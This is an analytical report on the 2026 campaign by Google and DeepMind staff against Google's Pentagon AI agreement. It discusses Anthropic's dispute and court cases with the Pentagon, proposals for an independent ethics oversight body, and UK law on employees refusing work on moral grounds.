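On the day Google signed the agreement, its employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The Next Web counted more than 580 signatures, including those of over 20 directors and vice presidents, and the number soon passed 600. About a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

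The signatories argued mainly that because the military isolates classified networks from the public internet, Google cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. Harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", they wrote, and only rejecting the work would guarantee that Google had no part in them. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples, but Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) quotes them as saying their concern "extends beyond" these.

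The letter's signatories did not ask Google to abandon unclassified work, where it can presumably see more. TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’* describes the letter as a call to reject any military use, which goes further than its central request. In an internal letter, more than 100 DeepMind employees instead asked for DeepMind's research and models to be kept out of weapons development and autonomous targeting.

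The open letter may have reached Pichai only hours before the signing, so it had almost no chance of changing the terms. But Google's leaders had known for months that many staff objected, and they did not reconsider afterwards. Miller (2026) reports in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that the Google executive Kent Walker defended the contract to employees on the Tuesday. Sofia Liguori, who signed the letter and later resigned, complained to Bloomberg that management's main response to such worries was to tell staff to trust it to sign good contracts.

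A Google director also resigned in June over the company's Pentagon contracts, Collins reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). By late October, two DeepMind researchers had left, and the BBC had found others who had done so or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### The case for working with the Pentagon

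In a brief public defence, carried by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. It presented classified and unclassified projects as parts of the same service to government. As the mention of a consortium implies, Google's competitors have signed too, but that alone is no reason to think the work is right.

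Supporters of the "any lawful use" standard have made a better case, arguing that in a democracy the elected government and the armed forces under it should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company's executives should not be able to overrule them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) also argues that if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over some lawful uses, commanders can't be sure the system will be available when they need it.

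Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Such a requirement would be a serious defect in a system for stopping missiles, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to decide whether an exception applies. The armed forces may also prefer a less capable model they can rely on to a better one with conditions.

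The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, it could have put those limits in its contracts. A defender could answer that the dispute is over who interprets the limits in doubtful cases, such as when a drone loses contact with its operator. This is a real difficulty, but it would be a reason to negotiate precise definitions, and Google reportedly accepted the word "appropriate" instead.

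These arguments explain why the Pentagon should want full control over what it buys, but they don't show that any company has to sell to it. Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". The campaign is asking Google to decline the business, so on this point its demand is easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's principle than Anthropic's conditions were.

### Anthropic's refusal

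Anthropic, the only leading American AI lab to refuse the Pentagon's terms, was willing to do military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the rules Anthropic had agreed with the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

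In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

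Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence. He relied partly on a power that Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries.

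OpenAI signed its own deal within hours. It announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater".

That February about 800 employees at Google and 100 at OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's stand. In March a group from the two companies filed a brief on Anthropic's behalf in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So when DeepMind staff asked for a union in May, many of their colleagues had already publicly supported a competitor against the department, which Google wanted as a customer.

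#### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that Hegseth had no authority to order its contractors to boycott the company. She also rejected the claim that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, since the company could not access, change or shut down its models once the Pentagon had installed them.

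The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

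On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the ruling against the wider boycott and the ruling in favour of the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic both stand. The Pentagon did not wait for the outcome. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

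### What refusing could cost Google

The lost sales would be small, since an agreement worth at most $200 million is about 0.05% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Google would give up more in future business, because the Pentagon's AI spending is growing quickly. The Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and for 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone.

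Retaliation could cost far more. Anthropic told the Californian court that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it to raise concerns, and one partner moved a government project to a competing model. The revenue figures were the company's own estimates, made for a lawsuit, and Judge Lin's order prevented the worst losses. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the dispute.

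The government would find it harder to boycott Google in a similar way, because so many military contractors use its email, cloud services and phones. But Google also has more to lose from a hostile administration, including in the Justice Department's antitrust cases against it.

Anthropic's experience is an imperfect guide, because it wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon on its own conditions. The appeals court was concerned that a supplier's product might fail the military in use, and a company that stops supplying altogether doesn't create that risk for long. Judge Lin, however, thought Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the punishment. Google might therefore be safest if it let the agreement lapse quietly, but that would be almost impossible after a union had publicly demanded it.

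The legal position is also unsettled for companies that refuse. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. Hegseth has also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and nobody has tested in court whether the government could use it to force an AI company to supply a model for war. If it could, even a complete withdrawal by Google might not stop the military from using Gemini.

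A refusal by Google probably wouldn't deprive the military of much either. The Pentagon signed eight suppliers partly to avoid depending on any one of them. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so Google is easier to replace than it was in the spring. Anthropic was replaceable too, as was Google itself when Palantir took over Project Maven. This weakens any claim that a refusal would restrain the war in Iran.

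### How the campaign's demand differs from Anthropic's limits

The Communication Workers Union's press statement calls for an end to use of Google's AI by the US military for any purpose. This goes much further than the kind of limits that Anthropic defended, which news reports often present as the DeepMind campaign's demand. The table compares the union's demand with the reported terms of Google's agreement, Anthropic's two limits and the open letter.

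| Use by the US military | Google's agreement, as reported | Anthropic's limits | The open letter | The campaign's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon that attacks without human approval | Discouraged, perhaps not forbidden | Ruled out | Ruled out on classified networks | Ruled out |
| Ranking targets for an officer who approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out on classified networks | Ruled out |
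| Mass surveillance of Americans | Discouraged, perhaps not forbidden | Ruled out | Ruled out on classified networks | Ruled out |
| Summarising unclassified meeting notes | Allowed under Google's earlier work | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |

Anthropic would have permitted the list of targets in the earlier example, because an officer approves each strike. Many people who signed the letter supporting Anthropic may be comfortable with that. Others may have supported Anthropic's limits as the best available at the time. The campaign can't assume that all 800 Google signatories agree with its demand.

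The open letter contains a strong argument for going further than Anthropic did. The Californian court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If Google had won the same two limits, it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word, as the signatories feared. Such a promise still has some value, because officials and their lawyers usually try to follow contracts and a whistleblower could expose a breach. The Pentagon was also determined to remove Anthropic's limits, which suggests that it expected to be bound by them.

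That argument supports refusing classified work, where Google cannot see what happens, but not cutting off unclassified office tools. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and most of what they do with Gemini is probably routine. To justify ending that too, the campaign needs to argue either that nobody should help this military at all while it fights as it does or, as in its statement on Israel, that administrative help makes killing easier.

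Nolan reports the demand as covering the Department of Defense, which employs many civilians and includes the National Security Agency, an intelligence service that "the US military" might not cover. Under either wording, Google could keep supplying the CIA and the immigration authorities. It could also supply Britain's armed forces, which the CWU's statement doesn't mention, although their work might fall under the separate demand on weapons and surveillance.

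By 5 December there were no reports that Google had ended or narrowed its work for the Pentagon. If the unions ever negotiate over that work, a ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would be easier to obtain than an end to US military use, but it would leave most of the work in place.

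## An independent ethics oversight body

The CWU wants "the creation of an independent ethics oversight body", according to a press statement that AFP quoted. Even if Google accepted limits on military work, somebody would have to judge whether a particular contract stayed within them, and at present Google and its customers do that.

The union has published almost nothing else about this body. The Communication Workers Union's release of 20 May added only that the company should create it. The published demands leave open who would choose the members, whether they could see secret contracts or block them, and whether staff would have seats. A union has some reason to keep such details for the negotiations, but Google could satisfy the current wording by appointing a few professors without giving them any information.

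The body's power would also depend on which part of the company it oversaw. DeepMind develops Gemini, but Google Cloud sells it to governments, and one DeepMind employee told TIME in 2024 that military contracts were no longer really DeepMind's decision. A body with authority over DeepMind alone could review research and new models but not sales.

The DeepMind staff who signed that year's letter wanted a body to keep their technology away from military clients, which would have meant enforcing a ban. The word "oversight" suggests that members would instead consider each case and might approve some military work. Even a body that did its job well could therefore disappoint employees who want to end all Israeli and American military use.

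One researcher told Nolan about several places where staff might win a seat. Alphabet's board would probably be the least useful of these, though it sounds the most powerful. Shareholders elect the directors, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. Directors must also act for the company and its shareholders, and a board rarely looks at contracts as small, by Alphabet's standards, as the one with the Pentagon. But a staff member with a seat in Google's ethics reviews would see the proposal before anyone signed it.

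### What Google and DeepMind have tried

Google and DeepMind have set up several such bodies since 2014, but none had both real independence and the power to stop a sale.

| Body | Who chose the members | What they could see | Whether they could stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, agreed in 2014 | Google and DeepMind, which never published the names | Unknown | Reportedly yes, for one future technology |
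| Review panel for DeepMind's health business, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | The business's staff and documents | No, but they could publish criticism |
| Google's external advisory council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, because they never met | No |
| Current internal reviews | Google and DeepMind managers | Proposals and new models; access to classified work is unclear | Yes, if senior managers agree |

DeepMind's founders reportedly made the ethics board a condition of the sale to Google. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a signed agreement gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind built. That control would not have covered the sale of ordinary image recognition to an army. According to TIME, the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles. This left staff with rules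 but no independent group to apply them.

The health panel worked better. Its unpaid outside members reviewed DeepMind's work with National Health Service patient records and published annual reports, some critical. The panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb the health business. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, counts the panel among several failed experiments in governing AI. But its members seem to have done what DeepMind asked of them, and a corporate reorganisation was enough to end the panel.

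Google announced its external advisory council on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it nine days later. The council had eight members, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. Google had chosen the members without consulting its staff, and the council's collapse is a good argument for giving staff some part in the appointments.

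DeepMind's founders sought legal independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that they considered a structure normally used by non-profits, but told staff in 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes the plan as a semi-independent board that Pichai refused.

Hassabis first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good character, according to his remarks to Mallaby in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*. He later decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a say in their decisions. He argued that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to ...".

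Turner replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure with no transparency and worse incentives, including shares in the company and friendships with colleagues. This is persuasive, especially since the Pentagon agreement contains no known binding limits. But Hassabis has a point about boards. In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to reinstate him within days because staff and investors revolted.

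#### The reviews Google has now

Today Google relies on internal reviews. DeepMind has had a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by its own managers, which assesses research and new models. Google Cloud has run separate reviews of what it sells, and these can lead it to turn down work. Reuters reported in 2021 that it had refused a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to.

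The best recent example is Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, if the ethics review was the reason. A spokesperson said publicly that Google wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

Most employees could not have known about the review until Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed it 11 weeks later. By then, Google had signed the Pentagon agreement. A drone swarm is also an easy case because its purpose is obvious. When a customer buys a general model for any lawful purpose, the reviewers have no specific use to object to.

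EconoTimes noted in October that Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work. Google does not appear to have publicly disclosed who oversees its military contracts or what they can refuse.

### A military contract from proposal to decision

Turner, a former employee, has published the most detailed design for an oversight body at a company like Google, as part of the draft contract limits that Hassabis received in April. The union has not adopted Turner's proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). Turner had hoped that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, would lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea and left the company in August.

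The chief scientist would appoint the body's seven members. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with governments. The remaining member would have other expertise, such as the law of war. Members would spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews and would have four full-time staff.

Suppose the intelligence unit in the earlier example, which wants Gemini to rank buildings for an officer to approve as targets, asks Google for a new contract on a classified network.

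A researcher on the body would first decide whether the contract might involve targeting or the profiling of people. If it covered only translation or logistics, Google could sign at once and the body would check it within 15 working days. This contract clearly involves targeting, so the body has to review it before Google signs.

The body would be entitled to see the full terms and the military's legal analysis. Two or three members with security clearance would read the classified details and write an unclassified summary for the others. If a majority doubted the summary, they could ask another cleared expert, possibly from outside the company, to write a second one.

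The body would then judge whether the officer really controlled each strike. Turner sets no minimum time, but asks the body to consider how many recommendations each person has to check and how good the information is. An officer with 45 seconds per building would struggle to meet that standard. Google would also have to be able to monitor the system and suspend it within 72 hours. If the military wanted to run Gemini on a network that Google could not reach, the contract would fail for that reason alone.

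Suppose six of the seven members find against the contract. They have ten working days to reach that decision after confirming that the documents are complete, and can take ten more. They must report to the chief scientist within another two working days, and the chief scientist then has two more to approve the contract anyway or pass the decision to the chief executive. The process could therefore take 24 working days, or nearly five weeks, before it reached the chief executive.

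The chief executive could still sign the contract after giving the body a written explanation. If at least five members stood by their finding, the finding would go to a committee of Alphabet's board, which would not have to act. At the end of the year, AI staff would receive a report showing that management had overruled the body once, without naming the contract.

#### Advice or a veto

Turner is relying on embarrassment to restrain management. This might work on an executive who has to put a weak justification in writing. But Google publicly deleted its weapons pledge and then ignored a staff petition, so a number in an internal report probably wouldn't restrain it.

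The body would have stopped this contract if its vote had carried a veto. Turner gave it binding power only over the removal of the monitoring tools that would let Google detect misuse. This was a tactical choice, because Turner expected Google Cloud to resist anything stronger and even included some provisions to give away in negotiations. A union could ask for more. One compromise would be a veto that Alphabet's board could overturn only by a recorded vote, with the result announced to staff.

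The proposal's protections against closing or weakening the body are stronger. Google would have to give staff 30 days' notice before closing it, cutting its budget or moving AI work outside its oversight, and disclose any unresolved findings before closing it. If these rules had applied to the health panel, Google could still have absorbed the business, but it would have had to explain what would happen to the oversight. If the chief scientist left, the body's chair would take over appointing members, so Dean's departure would not have let Google choose friendlier ones.

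Few people would call this body independent, though. A senior executive picks every member, including the unelected researchers who make up the majority. The two members from the government business sit out only the deals that their own teams handled.

Elected staff members would make the oversight body more independent, but their colleagues would want to know what they had seen, and they often couldn't say. Turner partly addresses this by letting a member who resigns over the handling of a finding tell staff the general nature of the disagreement without management's approval.

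### Axon and Meta

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. They could only advise, but when they recommended against face recognition on body cameras in 2019, the company agreed not to sell it.

In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. It later set up a different advisory group. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

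The members of Axon's ethics board had more influence than their formal powers suggest, because they could publish their views and resign together, though they could resign only once. They also knew what Axon was planning. Members of an oversight body who lacked security clearance would not know the plans for a classified contract.

Since 2020, Meta's Oversight Board has decided appeals about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has promised to follow those decisions unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on general policy are not binding. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting in haste.

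Meta pays for the board through a trust, which protects it from sudden cuts. The company is still the trust's only contributor, and the online law journal Just Security describes this dependence as a vulnerability.

If Google copied this arrangement, outsiders might be able to rule on a single misuse of Gemini, such as the drone-footage request in the whistleblower's complaint. Google would still control the terms of the Pentagon agreement, because they would count as policy. Outside control over those terms would matter more to the campaign than rulings on single cases, since a contract that allows any lawful purpose settles most cases in advance.

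### Secrecy, shareholders and speed

Governments can lawfully keep military details from anyone without security clearance, so an oversight body may be unable to examine the contracts that matter most. One solution is to include members with clearance, as Turner suggests. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* proposes that legislators create independent technical bodies with clearance to test whether a contract's safeguards work in practice. These bodies would not depend on Google for members or funding.

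Either could work but would do little for the London staff. The United States normally gives top-secret clearance only to its own citizens, so a British union representative would have to rely on someone else's summary. Turner argues that these summaries would belong to the company and that the government could not classify them. That seems optimistic, because classified information stays classified when an employee rewrites it. A statement that a system had failed the test might be safe to share, but the reasons often wouldn't be.

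Shareholders are another obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* argues that a new chief executive or board can quietly revise a company's limits, and that directors' duties to investors discourage them from keeping expensive ones. Google's history shows that the risk of quiet revision is real, and Turner's notice period directly addresses it. The point about directors' duties is weaker, because American courts give directors wide freedom to decide what is good for a company in the long run. Directors could reasonably conclude that losing researchers or facing lawsuits would cost more than losing a contract.

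Turner supports the point about lawsuits with a 2026 ruling in which an American appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a military contractor, over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. No court has held an AI supplier liable in a similar way, but records of careful review could help a company defend itself. They could also hurt it badly if they showed that management had overruled a warning. Turner would have a company lawyer attend every discussion to keep the records confidential, but a lawyer's presence does not by itself guarantee confidentiality.

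The Pentagon objects that oversight causes delay. Its AI strategy of January 2026 labels several forms of oversight, including testing, as "blockers" and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive them, according to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the strategy. That month the Pentagon also gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for any lawful use. Even the longest review in Turner's scheme would have taken less than a fifth of that time, and the scheme would not have delayed most contracts.

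The Pentagon would find Google's power to suspend the service much harder to accept than a five-week wait before signing. Commanders can plan around the wait, but Google might switch off a system during a battle. Turner allows for narrower restrictions where a suspension would endanger soldiers, which helps, although Google would still decide.

### What staff and investors could learn

An oversight body would not necessarily provide the transparency that employees asked for when they spoke to WIRED, because its members might not tell their colleagues what they learned.

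Under Turner's proposal, anyone assigned to a government project could ask whether it met the company's standards and would get an answer within ten working days. The answer might be that the project complied, that a review was under way or that management had overruled a finding against it. Employees could also report concerns anonymously to the body's staff. The Toda Peace Institute recommends that AI developers publicly report which safeguards their government contracts include and which they have waived.

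Publishing a few clauses would not show whether a limit is enforceable, because that depends on the kind of agreement it is in. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, notes that many military AI deals may fall outside the standard federal procurement rules. In those deals, the two sides negotiate even the procedure for settling disputes. More openness would also help little where Google itself cannot see what a government does with Gemini.

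In April 2026, investors holding about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, less than 0.1% of the company, wrote to ask it for similar information. It is not clear whether Alphabet has answered. The investors could put a proposal to a shareholder vote, as others did in 2025 with the audit of customers in conflict zones. Such votes are normally only advisory, and Page and Brin could defeat the proposal by themselves.

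## A right to refuse work on moral grounds

Weatherbed reports that the campaign also demands that each employee have the right to abstain from projects that violate their "personal moral or ethical standards". The campaign wants this because even a strong oversight body would sometimes approve work that some employees think is wrong.

Because the standards are personal, an employee would not have to show that a project was illegal or broke Google's own rules. The organisers told Steinhorn that they want the right written into a collective agreement.

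The published versions leave out most of the practical details, such as whether Google would have to find the employee other work, how much notice she would have to give, and whether a manager could hold the refusal against her when considering a promotion. These details matter because anyone can already refuse a task and take the consequences, so the right would add something only if it protected people from them.

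### What UK law protects now

Employees in Britain must obey instructions that are lawful, reasonable and within the scope of their job. The courts treat this duty as part of every employment contract, even if it isn't written down. If an engineer whose job is to improve Gemini refuses to improve it, she is breaking her contract, and Google may discipline and perhaps dismiss her.

An employee does not have to obey an unlawful order. Assisting genocide or a war crime is an offence under the International Criminal Court Act 2001, so she could refuse an instruction that would make her a knowing accomplice. But she would need evidence connecting her own task to a crime, not just an accusation against the customer. An engineer working on a general-purpose model will hardly ever have such evidence.

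Even when an employee has broken her contract, her employer must act reasonably in dismissing her. At present she can bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a period due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027. An employment tribunal would ask whether Google had warned her, listened to her reasons and considered moving her to another team. Google has many teams, so dismissing her without trying to move her might well be unfair. Even if she won, she would probably not get her job back, because tribunals usually award money instead.

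#### Protection of belief

The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Tribunals use a set of tests from *Grainger v Nicholson*, a 2009 case about a manager who believed in a moral duty to act on climate change:

- The person genuinely holds the belief.
- It is a belief, not an opinion based on the information available at the time.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
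- It is cogent, serious and important.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

Pacifism would easily pass the test, and a conviction that nobody should help to commit war crimes very probably would too. The view that Google should not work with the Pentagon under its present leaders looks more like an opinion about current events, though an employee could argue that it follows from a deeper belief.

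Beliefs about Israel can qualify for legal protection too. In August 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling in favour of David Miller, an academic whom the University of Bristol had dismissed over his anti-Zionist beliefs (Prinsley, 2026, *Ruling that David Miller was wrongfully dismissed by University of Bristol*). The ruling did not give such beliefs blanket protection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal rules professor’s anti-Zionist beliefs are legally protected*.

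An employee with a protected belief can't necessarily refuse tasks that conflict with it. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in the London borough of Islington, refused on religious grounds to register same-sex civil partnerships. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2009 that the council could require her to do so, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected her complaint in 2013. An employer may apply a general rule that disadvantages people with a particular belief if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

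Islington aimed to treat gay couples equally, which courts take very seriously, whereas Google would be aiming to serve a customer or run its teams efficiently. A tribunal might therefore expect Google to be more flexible, especially if a willing colleague could do the task. So a DeepMind engineer would have an arguable case, but she would find out whether she had been entitled to refuse only after losing her job.

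#### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing law protects workers who report wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's safety. The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show such wrongdoing and that reporting it is in the public interest. The wrongdoing can take place abroad.

If an engineer told her manager that an army was using Gemini to plan attacks on civilians, Google could not lawfully punish her for reporting it. But it could still tell her to carry on with her work, because the law protects her disclosure, not a refusal to work.

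#### Conscience clauses in medicine

Parliament has created a right to refuse work in a few areas, mostly in medicine. Under the Abortion Act 1967, nobody with a conscientious objection to abortion has a duty to participate in one, unless the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 contains a similar clause for fertility treatment and embryo research.

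Judges have read the abortion clause narrowly. In 1988 the House of Lords decided that it did not cover a health centre secretary who refused to type a referral letter. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising and supporting the staff who carried out abortions. The court held that to "participate" meant to take part in a hands-on capacity.

By that standard, almost nobody at DeepMind participates in a war. A clause copied from medicine would not protect most of the campaign's members, so the unions would have to negotiate a much broader one.

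### An engineer, one model and every customer

An engineer might be improving Gemini's ability to recognise small vehicles in aerial photographs for every customer, including insurers who want to count flooded cars. She might then learn from a news report that an army is using Gemini to analyse drone footage.

An employee who objects to her work can currently ask questions, object in writing and request a transfer. If she refuses to continue, she can rely only on claims for unfair dismissal and belief discrimination, which might fail. Whether the right the campaign demands would protect her depends on what counts as a "project". A narrow reading would cover only work for a particular customer, while a broad one would cover any work that violates her moral standards.

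| Her task | Protection today | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in the army's analysis of its drone footage | An arguable claim | Could refuse | Could refuse |
| Training a version of Gemini on the army's own images | An arguable claim | Could refuse | Could refuse |
| Improving vehicle recognition for all customers | A weaker claim | Probably could not refuse | Could refuse |
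| Making Gemini cheaper to run for all customers | A very weak claim | Could not refuse | Could refuse if she objects to the army having Gemini at all |
| Building a separate model to forecast storms | Almost none | Could not refuse | Could refuse only if she objects to working for Google at all |

The narrow reading would be easy to administer, but it mainly covers tasks that DeepMind's researchers seldom do. For example, when someone with an Israeli military email address asked for help with drone footage in 2024, Google's customer support staff handled the request. The broad reading covers the researchers' own work, but its limits are hard to define. Google sells the same model to all its customers, so nearly every improvement to Gemini reaches the military ones too.

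Vehicle recognition is the most difficult case. The engineer's purpose is peaceful, but her contribution is specific and she can now foresee how the army will benefit from it. That seems to give her a better reason to refuse than a colleague who makes the whole model slightly cheaper. An agreement could therefore cover work that makes a substantial and foreseeable difference to the use an employee objects to. People would disagree about what counts as "substantial", but they could at least base their arguments on the facts of a task.

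Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on a similar problem in 1989, after doctors at a pharmaceutical company refused to help develop an anti-vomiting drug. The drug had an obvious use for cancer patients, but company papers also mentioned soldiers with radiation sickness in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a genuine conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, without judging whether the employee's moral view is correct. It also considered whether the employee should have foreseen the conflict when taking the job, how badly the employer needed that person for the task, and whether the problem was likely to recur. If the employer had no other suitable work, it could still dismiss the employee.

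This approach rests on Germany's constitutional guarantee of freedom of conscience, so a British tribunal would not have to follow it, but the unions could borrow it. An engineer who joined DeepMind in 2019, when Google still promised not to build weapons, could reasonably say that she hadn't expected this conflict, though someone who joined in the summer of 2026 could hardly say so.

The right would also depend on employees knowing how their work is used. The engineer in the example happened to read a news report. If the army used Gemini only on a classified network, she would probably never find out, and would have no reason to refuse.

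The DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork appears to recognise the limits of individual conscience. The employee points out that engineers can contribute to military AI without intending to, and argues that protection against this "can only be reached through political means". This is an argument for a union and for limits on contracts more than for a right to refuse. Such a right would let an engineer avoid taking part personally, but it would not stop the army from using Gemini.

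### The Google engineers of 2018 and the journalists' clause

Individual refusal has delayed military work at Google before. In June 2018 Bloomberg reported that nine engineers, known to colleagues as the Group of Nine, had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed it to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for sensitive government contracts. After the engineers refused, Urs Hölzle, a senior executive, told staff that Google would postpone the feature.

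An air gap does no harm in itself, and a bank might want one, so the work the engineers refused was some distance from any weapon, much like the work of the engineer who improves vehicle recognition. Their refusal was effective because the feature mattered mainly to one kind of customer and Google needed their skills to build it. Neither is usually true of a general improvement to Gemini.

They had no formal right to refuse, and the delay was temporary. Google has since built an air-gapped cloud that the US government has cleared for secret and top-secret data, and offers Gemini on it.

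British journalists have campaigned for a formal right to refuse work on moral grounds for much longer. The National Union of Journalists (NUJ) argues that journalists should be able to refuse assignments that would break the union's code of conduct, and wants employers to put this into contracts. In 2004, members at the Daily Express, who complained of pressure to write hostile stories about Gypsies, asked the Press Complaints Commission to add a conscience clause to its code. The commission refused because it considered this a matter for employers and their staff.

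The Leveson Inquiry into the press was more sympathetic, recommending in 2012 that the industry consider a contract term protecting journalists from discipline if they refused to breach the industry's code. Most national newspapers later joined a new regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which set up a confidential whistleblowing hotline but did not require its members to adopt the clause. British journalists still have no general right of this kind, despite years of campaigning.

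The NUJ was asking for less than the DeepMind staff are asking for. To refuse work, a journalist would have to point to a rule in a written code, such as the one against discriminatory material, and an editor could dispute whether the story broke it. A DeepMind employee could refuse based on their own moral views. Google might find it easier to accept a right to refuse work that breaks its AI Principles, but that right would protect staff much less now that the Principles no longer rule out weapons.

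### Objections an employer could make

According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that staff can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. That position would rule out bargaining over a right of refusal. Even if the unions overcame this argument, Google could still object to the right itself.

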